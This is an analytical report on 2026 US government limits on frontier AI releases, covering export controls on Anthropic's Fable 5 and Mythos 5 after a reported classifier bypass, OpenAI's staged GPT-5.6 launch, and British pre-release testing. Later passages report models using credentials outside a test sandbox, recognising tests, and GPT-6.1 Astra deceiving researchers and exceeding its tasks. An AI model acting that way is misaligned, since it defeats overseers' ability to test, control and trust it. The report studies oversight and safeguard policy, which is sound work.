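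Lutnick's letter restricted only foreign nationals, but he seems to have understood that it would remove the models for everyone. According to a reporter's post reproduced on Backlist, Amodei told him, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." If the exchange is accurate, the government would have trouble arguing that Anthropic alone chose to cut off its American users. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

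### How serious the bypass was

Both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had got around a safeguard, but they disagreed about what this had exposed. Fox Business, relaying the administration's case, said the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic maintained that it had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

Anthropic later tested its claim on other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass gave foreign intelligence services nothing they couldn't get from other models, including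 a Chinese one.

The post also explains why Fable would block fairly harmless requests. Anthropic uses classifiers, small AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably innocent because this lowers the chance of missing a dangerous one. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got the model to do something within this margin but never reached the abilities that the classifiers mainly guard against misuse of.

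That is a good answer to the claim that Fable had turned into Mythos, but it does less to address the worry that somebody else would soon get further. Any bypass shows that the classifiers make mistakes, and Anthropic expected people to find some narrow but harmful jailbreaks. Officials could reasonably have wanted more testing even if they did not believe the bypass was already dangerous.

There was very little independent assessment. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, said she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by thezvi, quotes her conclusion that the report's findings "should never have triggered an export control". Axios reports that the administration was annoyed that Anthropic had enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat". Axios doesn't name the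 expert, who may or may not have been Moussouris. An expert's politics don't determine whether a technical finding is correct, and the administration has not published the NSA's evidence.

On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, sent an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. They supported Anthropic's position and asked the administration to lift the restrictions. The letter is evidence that many cybersecurity professionals thought the ban was bad policy. It is much weaker evidence about the bypass itself because, if Moussouris is right, hardly any of the signatories had seen the report.

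CAISI eventually tested both the original and improved safeguards. Anthropic says the testers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is only the company's account, but misrepresenting a Commerce Department office on the day Commerce lifted the controls would have been a considerable risk. If it is accurate, testers in Lutnick's own department thought highly of the original safeguards, which he had judged inadequate.

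### The talks in Washington

Over the weekend, Lutnick and Cairncross held several calls, some hours long, with Anthropic co-founder and chief compute officer Tom Brown. The company meanwhile sent senior safeguards researchers to Washington, according to *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026). A White House official said easing the controls would probably take more than a few days, but that a faster solution was possible and "up to Anthropic".

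Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Axios named Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini as the company's delegation, and a source told Reuters that Cairncross had joined the meeting. Officials had also scheduled meetings for Anthropic with the CIA and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to discuss how the company should follow the June order.

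According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic said that no developer could provide them, and many security experts agreed. Herrera and Nolan found that the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and develop a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak was seriously dangerous. This plan gave officials a way to drop their demand without having to say that Fable had been safe all along.

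Lutnick led the negotiations but couldn't settle them alone. The Los Angeles Times reported that the restrictions would end only once officials across the administration had approved, and Commerce was trying to get everyone to agree. Anthropic therefore had to satisfy people in several offices, some of whom had different concerns about its models.

Amodei spent the first weekend phoning officials without success. People familiar with the talks said he then took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction. Officials had complained about Anthropic's manner almost as much as about its safeguards. One source close to the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had begun by saying "this is not a real issue", and that the solution might simply be a change of attitude. Anonymous officials repeatedly portrayed Amodei as arrogant and aloof, according to Fortune (2026), though Anthropic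 disputes their accounts.

Lutnick addressed his letter of 12 June to Amodei and his letter of 26 June to Brown, which fits the reports of a change in who dealt with him. It's hard to tell how much the change achieved, because Anthropic was also improving its safeguards during those two weeks. The new arrangement lasted. In September, Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) described Brown as instrumental in repairing the relationship. It also reported that Lutnick had introduced Brown to ministers at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where Brown praised a post by Trump in favour of data centres.

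### Mythos 5 returned first

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to a list of organisations. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The list contained large companies and government agencies, all of them American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lutnick could still change the list at any time, The State of AI reported.

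Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. It had a small number of known users, so officials could approve each organisation, and the organisation could vouch for its staff. Fable 5, by contrast, was meant for anyone with an account.

The exemption for foreign employees also removed one of the most awkward parts of the original order. An Indian engineer at an approved company could now use Mythos without a licence.

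Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The word "releases" could mean anything from telling officials the launch date to letting them choose it. The letter didn't clear Fable for release, though people close to the negotiations told Semafor that the talks were moving in that direction.

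### What each side conceded

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. Glasswing's international partners still had to wait for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to expand access but gave no date.

The most concrete concession was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags innocent requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic therefore made its product somewhat worse to block behaviour it considered mostly harmless, which suggests that it did so partly to get Fable back.

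Anthropic also made four wider commitments. It would give government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks and misuse, devote staff and computing power to joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued work begun nearly two years earlier. The promises to provide safeguards along with the models and to assign technical staff to the testers seem more significant, because the problem Amazon had found was in the safeguards.

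In the table, "confirmed" means the term appears in Anthropic's posts or in the parts of Lutnick's letters that news organisations quoted or described after seeing them. "Reported" means the term depends on other accounts.

| Item | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Changed safeguards for Fable 5 | Confirmed | Anthropic describes the new classifier and its side effects |
| Continued testing before release | Confirmed as a promise | Anthropic gives no minimum period and no rule for what happens after a bad result |
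| Approved users for Mythos 5 | Confirmed | Lutnick's letter of 26 June refers to a list; the criteria for choosing the organisations are unknown |
| Duty to tell the government about malicious activity | Confirmed | It appears in the letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw |
| Work on a jailbreak severity scale | Confirmed | Anthropic presents it as a project with other companies |
| Government part in writing that scale | Reported | Politico described a joint framework, according to Herrera and Nolan |
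| Government approval of Fable 5 before launch | Reported | The claim comes from Anthropic's side |
| Government say over the timing of future launches | Unknown | The letter of 26 June mentions "releases" without explanation |
| Standard that Fable 5 had to meet before it could return | Unknown | Neither side has published one |

In return, Anthropic got its models back but no guarantee that it could keep them online. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if the company broke its commitments. The first condition could cover almost anything. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce", which seems fair.

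The settlement also did little about the danger Lutnick cited on 12 June, that foreign military intelligence might use the models. Anthropic announced no nationality checks for Fable in its post, and the model went back to customers around the world. Reporting malicious activity might help catch a foreign agent, but the main change was to the safeguards. This makes it more likely that the jailbreak was the real concern about Fable, and that Lutnick cited military intelligence mainly to fit the regulation he was using.

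### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic is drafting the severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal in its post would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, can already do.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
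- Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill and effort a person needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability depends on how easily somebody can get hold of the technique.

Amazon's finding would score low for capability gain and breadth if Anthropic's evidence is right, but high on both if the bypass opened up everything Mythos could do, as the administration said. Using the scale, the two sides could at least have seen on 12 June what they disagreed about. They could then have tested the capability gain directly by giving the same tasks to other models, as Anthropic did over the following two weeks.

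The published outline doesn't say how to combine the four scores or when a developer should withdraw a model. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Most governments would want to act well before that. Anthropic has also promised to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock, and to run a programme through which outside researchers can submit them.

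The capability criterion compares a jailbreak with existing tools, so the jailbreak's score falls whenever another company releases a stronger model, even if the jailbreak can do as much damage as before. That makes sense for deciding whether to restrict one product, since an attacker could switch to another. But if every developer used the scale this way, the accepted level of risk could keep rising without anyone deciding to raise it.

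Developers also have an interest in giving jailbreaks of their own models low scores, so the scale would be more convincing if CAISI or another outside body checked the scores. The public accounts of the 30 June settlement don't show that the government accepted the four criteria.

### What approval before launch was worth

If the government did approve Fable, the approval had no legal force and protected Anthropic for only three days.

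The approval may still have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding the bypass that Amazon reported to the government two days after launch. New testers often try things that earlier ones didn't. Approval before launch can only mean that nobody has found a serious enough problem yet, so a government that approves models will sometimes need to reverse an approval.

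Anthropic needed to know in advance what kind of discovery would reopen the decision, who would show it the evidence, and how long it would have to respond. It knew none of this on 12 June. In a statement that night, the company said that the government had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, but that it thought the government should be able to block unsafe launches through a transparent process set out in law.

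The approval was also weak because the people who tested Fable couldn't commit Bessent, Cairncross or Lutnick to accepting the results. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen, but Anthropic had said publicly at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. Anyone who approved Fable therefore had reason to know that somebody might jailbreak it. If the officials who acted on 12 June considered that risk unacceptable, they needed to say so before the launch.

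### Why the administration acted so abruptly

Officials say new evidence made the controls necessary. The timing supports this, since Jassy spoke to Bessent on 11 June and Lutnick sent the letter the next day. The NSA's reported check also suggests that officials didn't simply take Amazon's word. Amazon is an unlikely source of a hostile campaign, because it had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. But the published technical evidence mostly supports Anthropic, and the administration hasn't released anything to rebut it.

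The earlier quarrel over the Glasswing list is a better explanation for Lutnick's restrictions on Mythos 5 than a problem with Fable's safeguards, because Mythos never had all of those safeguards and went only to selected partners. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* cites a report linking the controls to suspected Chinese access, and Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions reports that a Chinese group had gained access to a model. The settlement terms also fit this explanation, since Mythos returned with a list of approved users and Fable with a new classifier. Officials probably had two separate concerns and addressed both in one letter.

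The evidence of poor coordination is strong. One part of the government had reportedly cleared Fable while another was pressing for emergency controls. Anthropic and the officials interpreted the June order's requirements differently before anyone had written the procedure. Axios' sources said the speed of the technology and the clash of personalities had led the government to hastily deploy a "blunt instrument". Chatham House called the whole series of decisions "flip-flopping".

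The role of political hostility is harder to assess, because there was plenty of it but little evidence ties it directly to the letter. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" in April, during the Pentagon's dispute with the company, and Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. Jassy had warned Bessent about every company's frontier models, yet only Anthropic received a letter that week. The complaints about Amodei's tone also suggest that a company on better terms with the White House might have been given more time.

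Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and wrote that weekend that the matter "should be easily resolved". Officials had approved more than 100 organisations for Mythos only weeks earlier, which they had little reason to do if they wanted to punish the company. One official told Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic another chance and now felt betrayed. That fits a recent loss of trust better than long-planned revenge.

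Most likely, Amazon's warning prompted the decision, and officials who already distrusted Anthropic had no agreed procedure for a milder response. Their hostility probably made them less patient, but the two sides still reached a settlement within three weeks. In September, Lutnick told Axios that Anthropic was "back on the right side" because "they've done what we asked". When the interviewer asked whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick replied, "We trust Anthropic."

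## Release limits by government request: GPT-5.6 and later models

OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because the Trump administration asked it to. It gave the model to about 20 organisations on 26 June 2026 and to the public on 9 July. Nothing public suggests that the company had received a licence requirement like Anthropic's, so it could lawfully have offered the model to everyone in June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

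### A month of briefings

The GPT-5.6 family consists of Sol, the most powerful model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI showed the models to officials for about a month before the preview, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The briefings therefore began around the time Trump signed the June order and before Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models.

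Anthropic had also let government testers examine Fable 5 before launch, but those testers couldn't make commitments for the senior officials who later objected. Altman dealt with the White House himself, but the two sides hadn't agreed on terms after a month of contact. Axios reported that OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners.

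OpenAI's test results help explain the officials' concern. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) called Sol the company's most capable model yet for cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, Sol was competitive with the Mythos preview that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April, while producing about a third as much text. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

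But OpenAI also argued that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on Firefox and Chromium (the software underlying Google's browser), the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a full working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of "Critical", the higher of two cyber danger levels in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide what protections a model needs.

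### The request and Lutnick's call

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the administration built its system for testing new models. Neither office has the power to license or forbid a launch. On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told his staff that the launch would begin with a small group of partners because the federal government had requested it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*.

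Altman also discussed the model with Lutnick that Wednesday, and the two published accounts differ in tone. Axios's source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, relaying The Information, described a call in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model to the public without approval from government agencies.

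Both accounts come from unnamed sources, and neither mentions a threat of export controls. In both, Commerce Secretary Lutnick expected agencies to approve the model before its release. He had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier, so Altman knew what Lutnick could do if a company went ahead without approval.

Lutnick's warning is a little odd because, by the same account, OpenAI had already agreed to wait. One possible reason is that the request covered only the start of the launch. Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later, and Lutnick may have wanted to establish that OpenAI couldn't end the preview whenever it liked.

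### Who chose the first 20 customers

OpenAI's public statement suggests a smaller government role in choosing customers than Altman's memo to staff does. The company wrote that the preview was for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could simply mean that it had sent officials a list. But in the memo, sent on 25 June, Altman said the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", as The Information reported. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) also wrote, citing the company, that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model.

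The memo is probably the more reliable account. Altman was explaining an unwelcome restriction to his own employees and had little reason to exaggerate it. The memo also fits what Axios heard about the terms OpenAI hadn't expected. Tom's Hardware says the government handpicked the customers, but the other accounts say it approved them, so OpenAI may have proposed the names.

In its announcement, OpenAI named none of the organisations and gave no criteria for choosing them. The organisations could use the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding product, Codex. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the models were also available through Amazon's Bedrock platform. OpenAI expected to add more companies the following week. It said officials knew of its plans for a broad launch and supported them, as long as further testing raised no concerns.

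On the day the preview began, Lutnick also allowed a list of approved organisations to use Anthropic's Mythos 5. The government had imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic and only made a request to OpenAI, but customers of both companies needed official approval to use the new models.

### What OpenAI said about making this normal

The company objected in the post announcing the preview, writing that government control over access shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. Altman had told staff much the same a day earlier.

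OpenAI said it accepted the limits as a short-term step because they were "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". The request was enough to change the launch largely because OpenAI evidently thought that refusing would delay public release by more than two weeks, and Anthropic's experience gave it good reason to think so. OpenAI also wanted to help the administration design a process it could reuse for later models.

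OpenAI's objection was to officials approving customers one by one, without settled rules. It didn't object to government testing. Altman told CNBC on 9 July that testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*

OpenAI also had its own reasons for a staged release. It wrote in the same post that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and that this uncertainty was one reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases. It wanted to learn during the preview whether its filters blocked too much legitimate work. OpenAI might well have staged the launch in some way without the government's request. The clearest effects of the request were that very few customers got access and that officials had to approve them.

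Even a short delay had a commercial cost. Anthropic's Fable 5 was still off the market on 26 June, so a broad launch that day would have met less competition. By the time of the broad launch on 9 July, Fable had been back for more than a week. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute warned, in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, that unexplained use of export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models". OpenAI's case partly supports him, since the company slowed down without being ordered to. The 13-day delay was still worthwhile if the extra testing found something serious, but nobody has said publicly whether it did.

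### How the preview ended

CAISI ran more tests during the preview. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, who stayed to answer questions, a source told Axios. Late on Tuesday 7 July, the company announced that all three models would launch publicly on Thursday. It immediately began expanding the preview worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

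OpenAI and the White House then disagreed about whether officials had approved the launch. The company said it had received a green light from US government leadership, according to Smillie. A White House official denied this, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases and that any testing or meetings are voluntary.

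The official was right about the law, because the June order created no licence. But the statement isn't a convincing description of what happened. Two White House offices had asked for the limits, Lutnick had reportedly insisted on approval by agencies, and OpenAI launched only after it believed that officials were satisfied. OpenAI was also surprised by the number of customers it could have, which it wouldn't have been if it had made these decisions entirely by itself.

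Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Bessent, but he didn't describe the changes. Anthropic, by contrast, published an account of the new classifier it had built to get Fable back. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", although he had an interest in praising officials who would review his next model.

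He predicted that the next review would go much more smoothly. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 2 July, citing the Financial Times, that officials and companies were already discussing voluntary standards. These would set benchmarks and timelines for new models and clarify who could use them in the United States and abroad. An announcement was expected within a week but was delayed. The framework may give OpenAI the repeatable process it wanted, but the White House kept it secret after completing it in August, so OpenAI's customers can't read the rules.

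### American testing before British testing

In the administration's next known request, ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AISI their newest models for pre-release testing until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

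A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to review the models and secure American systems before the companies shared them with partners. The June order gave defenders early access for the same reason, but this time American defenders came ahead of an ally's testers. The official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out."

The request was about the order of testing, so it didn't necessarily exclude AISI, but in practice it could. If a company has a fixed launch date and US agencies need most of the weeks before it, the British testers may get only a few days, or no time at all. The company could avoid this by delaying the launch, but it would lose sales.

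Anthropic seems to have complied. It released Mythos 5.1 in early September without giving AISI access, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. It is unclear from that explanation whether Anthropic or the government set the US-only limit. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a September letter to a parliamentary committee.

OpenAI's response is less clear. De Zoete wrote that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, before its release on 3 September. OpenAI may have shared the model before ONCD made its request, or after US agencies had finished with it. The company declined to comment to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would also miss Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, all released on 22 September. Neither company appears to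 have confirmed this.

British officials played down the effect and said AISI still worked closely with the US government and both companies. The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who spent that week at the United Nations in New York promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety and regulation. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI rules as a "globalist scheme".

AISI could presumably still test Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, by signing up as a customer after launch. But Fable's safeguards would have hidden many of the cyber abilities the testers most wanted to measure, and Anthropic would have received the findings too late to act on them before release. American users could also be worse off, since AISI had found vulnerabilities in both companies' earlier models.

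The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to questions from Reuters. Later events fit the report, as AISI tested the model underlying Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them on 9 November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

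That test doesn't prove that the US government gave up first access, because US agencies may have examined the model first. The reversal also didn't settle whether the August framework itself restricts such sharing, which Conner still listed as an open question two days later.

### Major launches since August

The companies have released several more powerful models since the White House completed its framework. In the table, "not disclosed" means the launch coverage gives no clear answer, although a company may have said more in its technical documents. The table leaves out the length of the reviews because the launch coverage doesn't give it for any of these models.

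| Model and launch date | Known reviewers before release | Limits at launch | Who chose the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, early September | Not disclosed; AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 | Fable open to everyone; Mythos only for organisations in Anthropic's trusted access programmes | Anthropic ran the programmes; any government part in limiting Mythos to US organisations is not disclosed |
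| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | AISI; US review not disclosed | Phased rollout | Not disclosed |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Not disclosed; AISI reportedly did not receive it | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 22 September | Not disclosed; AISI reportedly did not receive them | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Gemini 4 Argon, announced 30 September | Not disclosed | Restricted initial access | Not disclosed |
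| GPT-6.1 Terra, late October | Not disclosed | Open to paying ChatGPT users and to developers, with the protections built for Astra | OpenAI chose the protections; any government part is not disclosed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | AISI and two private evaluators, METR and Frontier Design; US review not disclosed | Fable open to everyone; Mythos for verified organisations | Anthropic, by its own account |
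| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two models as the same system with different safeguards. Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) covers OpenAI's September launch. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) reports the restriction on Google's model.

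These gaps don't show that the government stopped reviewing models. If the official who described the US-first policy to Politico was right, agencies have been examining every new frontier model. The reviews may have become routine enough that nobody leaks them, or they may have become lighter. Outsiders can't tell which, because the government doesn't publish the results or a list of the models it has reviewed.

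The limits on GPT-5.6 look rather strange next to the release of GPT-6.1 Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates Terra as Critical for cybersecurity. By the company's definition, a Critical model can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't reach that level, yet only about 20 approved organisations could use it at first. Terra went to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers, at half the price of its predecessor.

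A model's capability therefore can't alone determine how widely a company may release it. Terra has the safeguards OpenAI developed for Astra, which it had designated its first Critical model on 1 September, and officials may have come to trust those safeguards. By October, several other companies had also released strong models, so holding back one more would have achieved less. The June limits may also have been stricter than necessary, since officials had no finished procedure then and had just seen a bypass of Fable's safeguards.

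Anthropic's launches have followed a steadier pattern, in which the public gets a version with strict filters and organisations the company has vetted get a less restricted one. In late June, only organisations on Lutnick's list could use Mythos 5. By November, organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's own verification programmes. Anthropic said it could offer Fable, the public version, to everyone because of its safeguards against misuse, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

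Anthropic has also eased the restrictions on both versions. Business customers outside the cyber programme can now use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The government worked closely with the company on a stricter filter in June, but there is no public record of whether CAISI has checked the looser safeguards.

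Anthropic tested its new Mythos 5.2 model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed test environment, that it had deliberately weakened. It reported that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But the 5.2 models expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. A government review would have the same problem, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

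### Limits the companies set themselves

In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of its flagship that it had planned to launch in October. It attributed the decision to its own researchers' concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against unauthorised behaviour.

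*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a blunter Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had given it. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done.

Officials had worried about what people might do with GPT-5.6, whereas OpenAI's researchers worried about what GPT-6.1 Astra might do on its own. A review that measures only cyber capability, as the June order provides, could easily miss the second problem. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also caused a longer delay than the government's request, which had put off the general release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the news of OpenAI's decision, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI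 Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The public also knows much more about why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra than about what changed in GPT-5.6. Officials are not known to have asked for the September decision, and the reported test results would be reason enough for a careful company to wait. Political pressure may still have influenced the decision, which became public a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump.

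Anthropic announced a broader delay of its own on 30 November. Amodei wrote that the company had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to allow at least six more weeks for safety and security work. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

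Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. It isn't clear how far that pause goes, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier. Either way, the company is delaying a model before training it, while the government has been asking for limits at a much later stage.

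### What recurs and what depended on the people involved

The models' cyber capabilities prompted every known government limit on a release, including the request about British testing. Most of the cases also involved staged access, in which some organisations get a model, or a less restricted version of it, before the public or instead of the public. Anthropic had already staged access in April without a government request. The government later took over, for a time, the decision about who got access first.

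The government also hasn't published its testers' findings or a standard that any of these models had to meet. Companies decide how much to reveal about the changes they make, which is why Anthropic's settlement is much easier to examine than OpenAI's.

Officials are known to have approved individual customers only in June, for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. This may have been a stopgap while the agencies were still writing the framework. Lutnick was personally involved in both cases, but nothing public suggests that he has intervened in launches since August. ONCD helped make the request to OpenAI and later made the request about AISI.

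Anthropic's licence requirement and the government's request to OpenAI had similar effects. The requirement lasted 18 days, and the request kept GPT-5.6 in preview for 13. Both companies negotiated with Lutnick and other senior officials, sent technical staff to Washington and made changes before a general release. But OpenAI never had to withdraw a product from paying customers, and it had a say in how the limits began. Its early briefings and better relations with the White House probably helped.

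The British case depended most on which officials were in charge at the time. Officials called the US-first rule a policy for every new frontier model, then reportedly dropped it within weeks. A developer planning a September launch would have had to leave AISI out or wait, while one planning the same launch in November could have sent AISI the model.

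## What each side can threaten, offer and withhold

Officials got OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 just by asking, so legal authority explains only part of what they can get. Much of the rest depends on what each side loses while they disagree and how much each can increase the other's losses.

### The means of pressure

| Who uses it | Means | Instance in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Export controls | Lutnick's letter took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days | The legal basis is doubtful for online access, and Americans lose the product too |
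| Government | Procurement bans | The Defense Department barred Claude from its own work and its contractors' work for it | The department has to replace a product it uses |
| Government | Secret standards | The NSA judges models against a classified benchmark | Companies can't aim for a standard they can't read |
| Government | Delay | The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 | It works only while the company would rather wait than fight |
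| Government | Public accusation | The Pentagon's technology chief attacked Anthropic on television the day after its shares began trading | Judges can use officials' statements as evidence of motive |
| Companies | Technical knowledge | Anthropic and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to explain their models | It matters less as government testers improve |
| Companies | Models the government wants | The NSA reportedly began using Mythos in April, weeks after Trump had ordered agencies to drop Anthropic | Rivals may offer something nearly as good |
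| Companies | Litigation | Anthropic sued the Defense Department in two courts | It is slow, and the company may lose |
| Companies | Allies in industry | Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic | The allies include competitors |
| Companies | Competition with China | Trump cited China when he put off signing the AI order in May | Officials use the same rivalry to justify controls |

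Some of these work better in combination. For example, a classified benchmark makes delay more effective because a company can't show that it has already met the standard.

Officials risk little by publicly accusing a company, but the accusation can hurt a company that is selling shares. On 20 November Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's research and technology, told CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks" to his department, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's shares had closed at $97.17 the day before and traded around $87.63 before the market opened that morning. Other things may have caused the fall, but Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, complained about the interview's timing.

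### What delay costs

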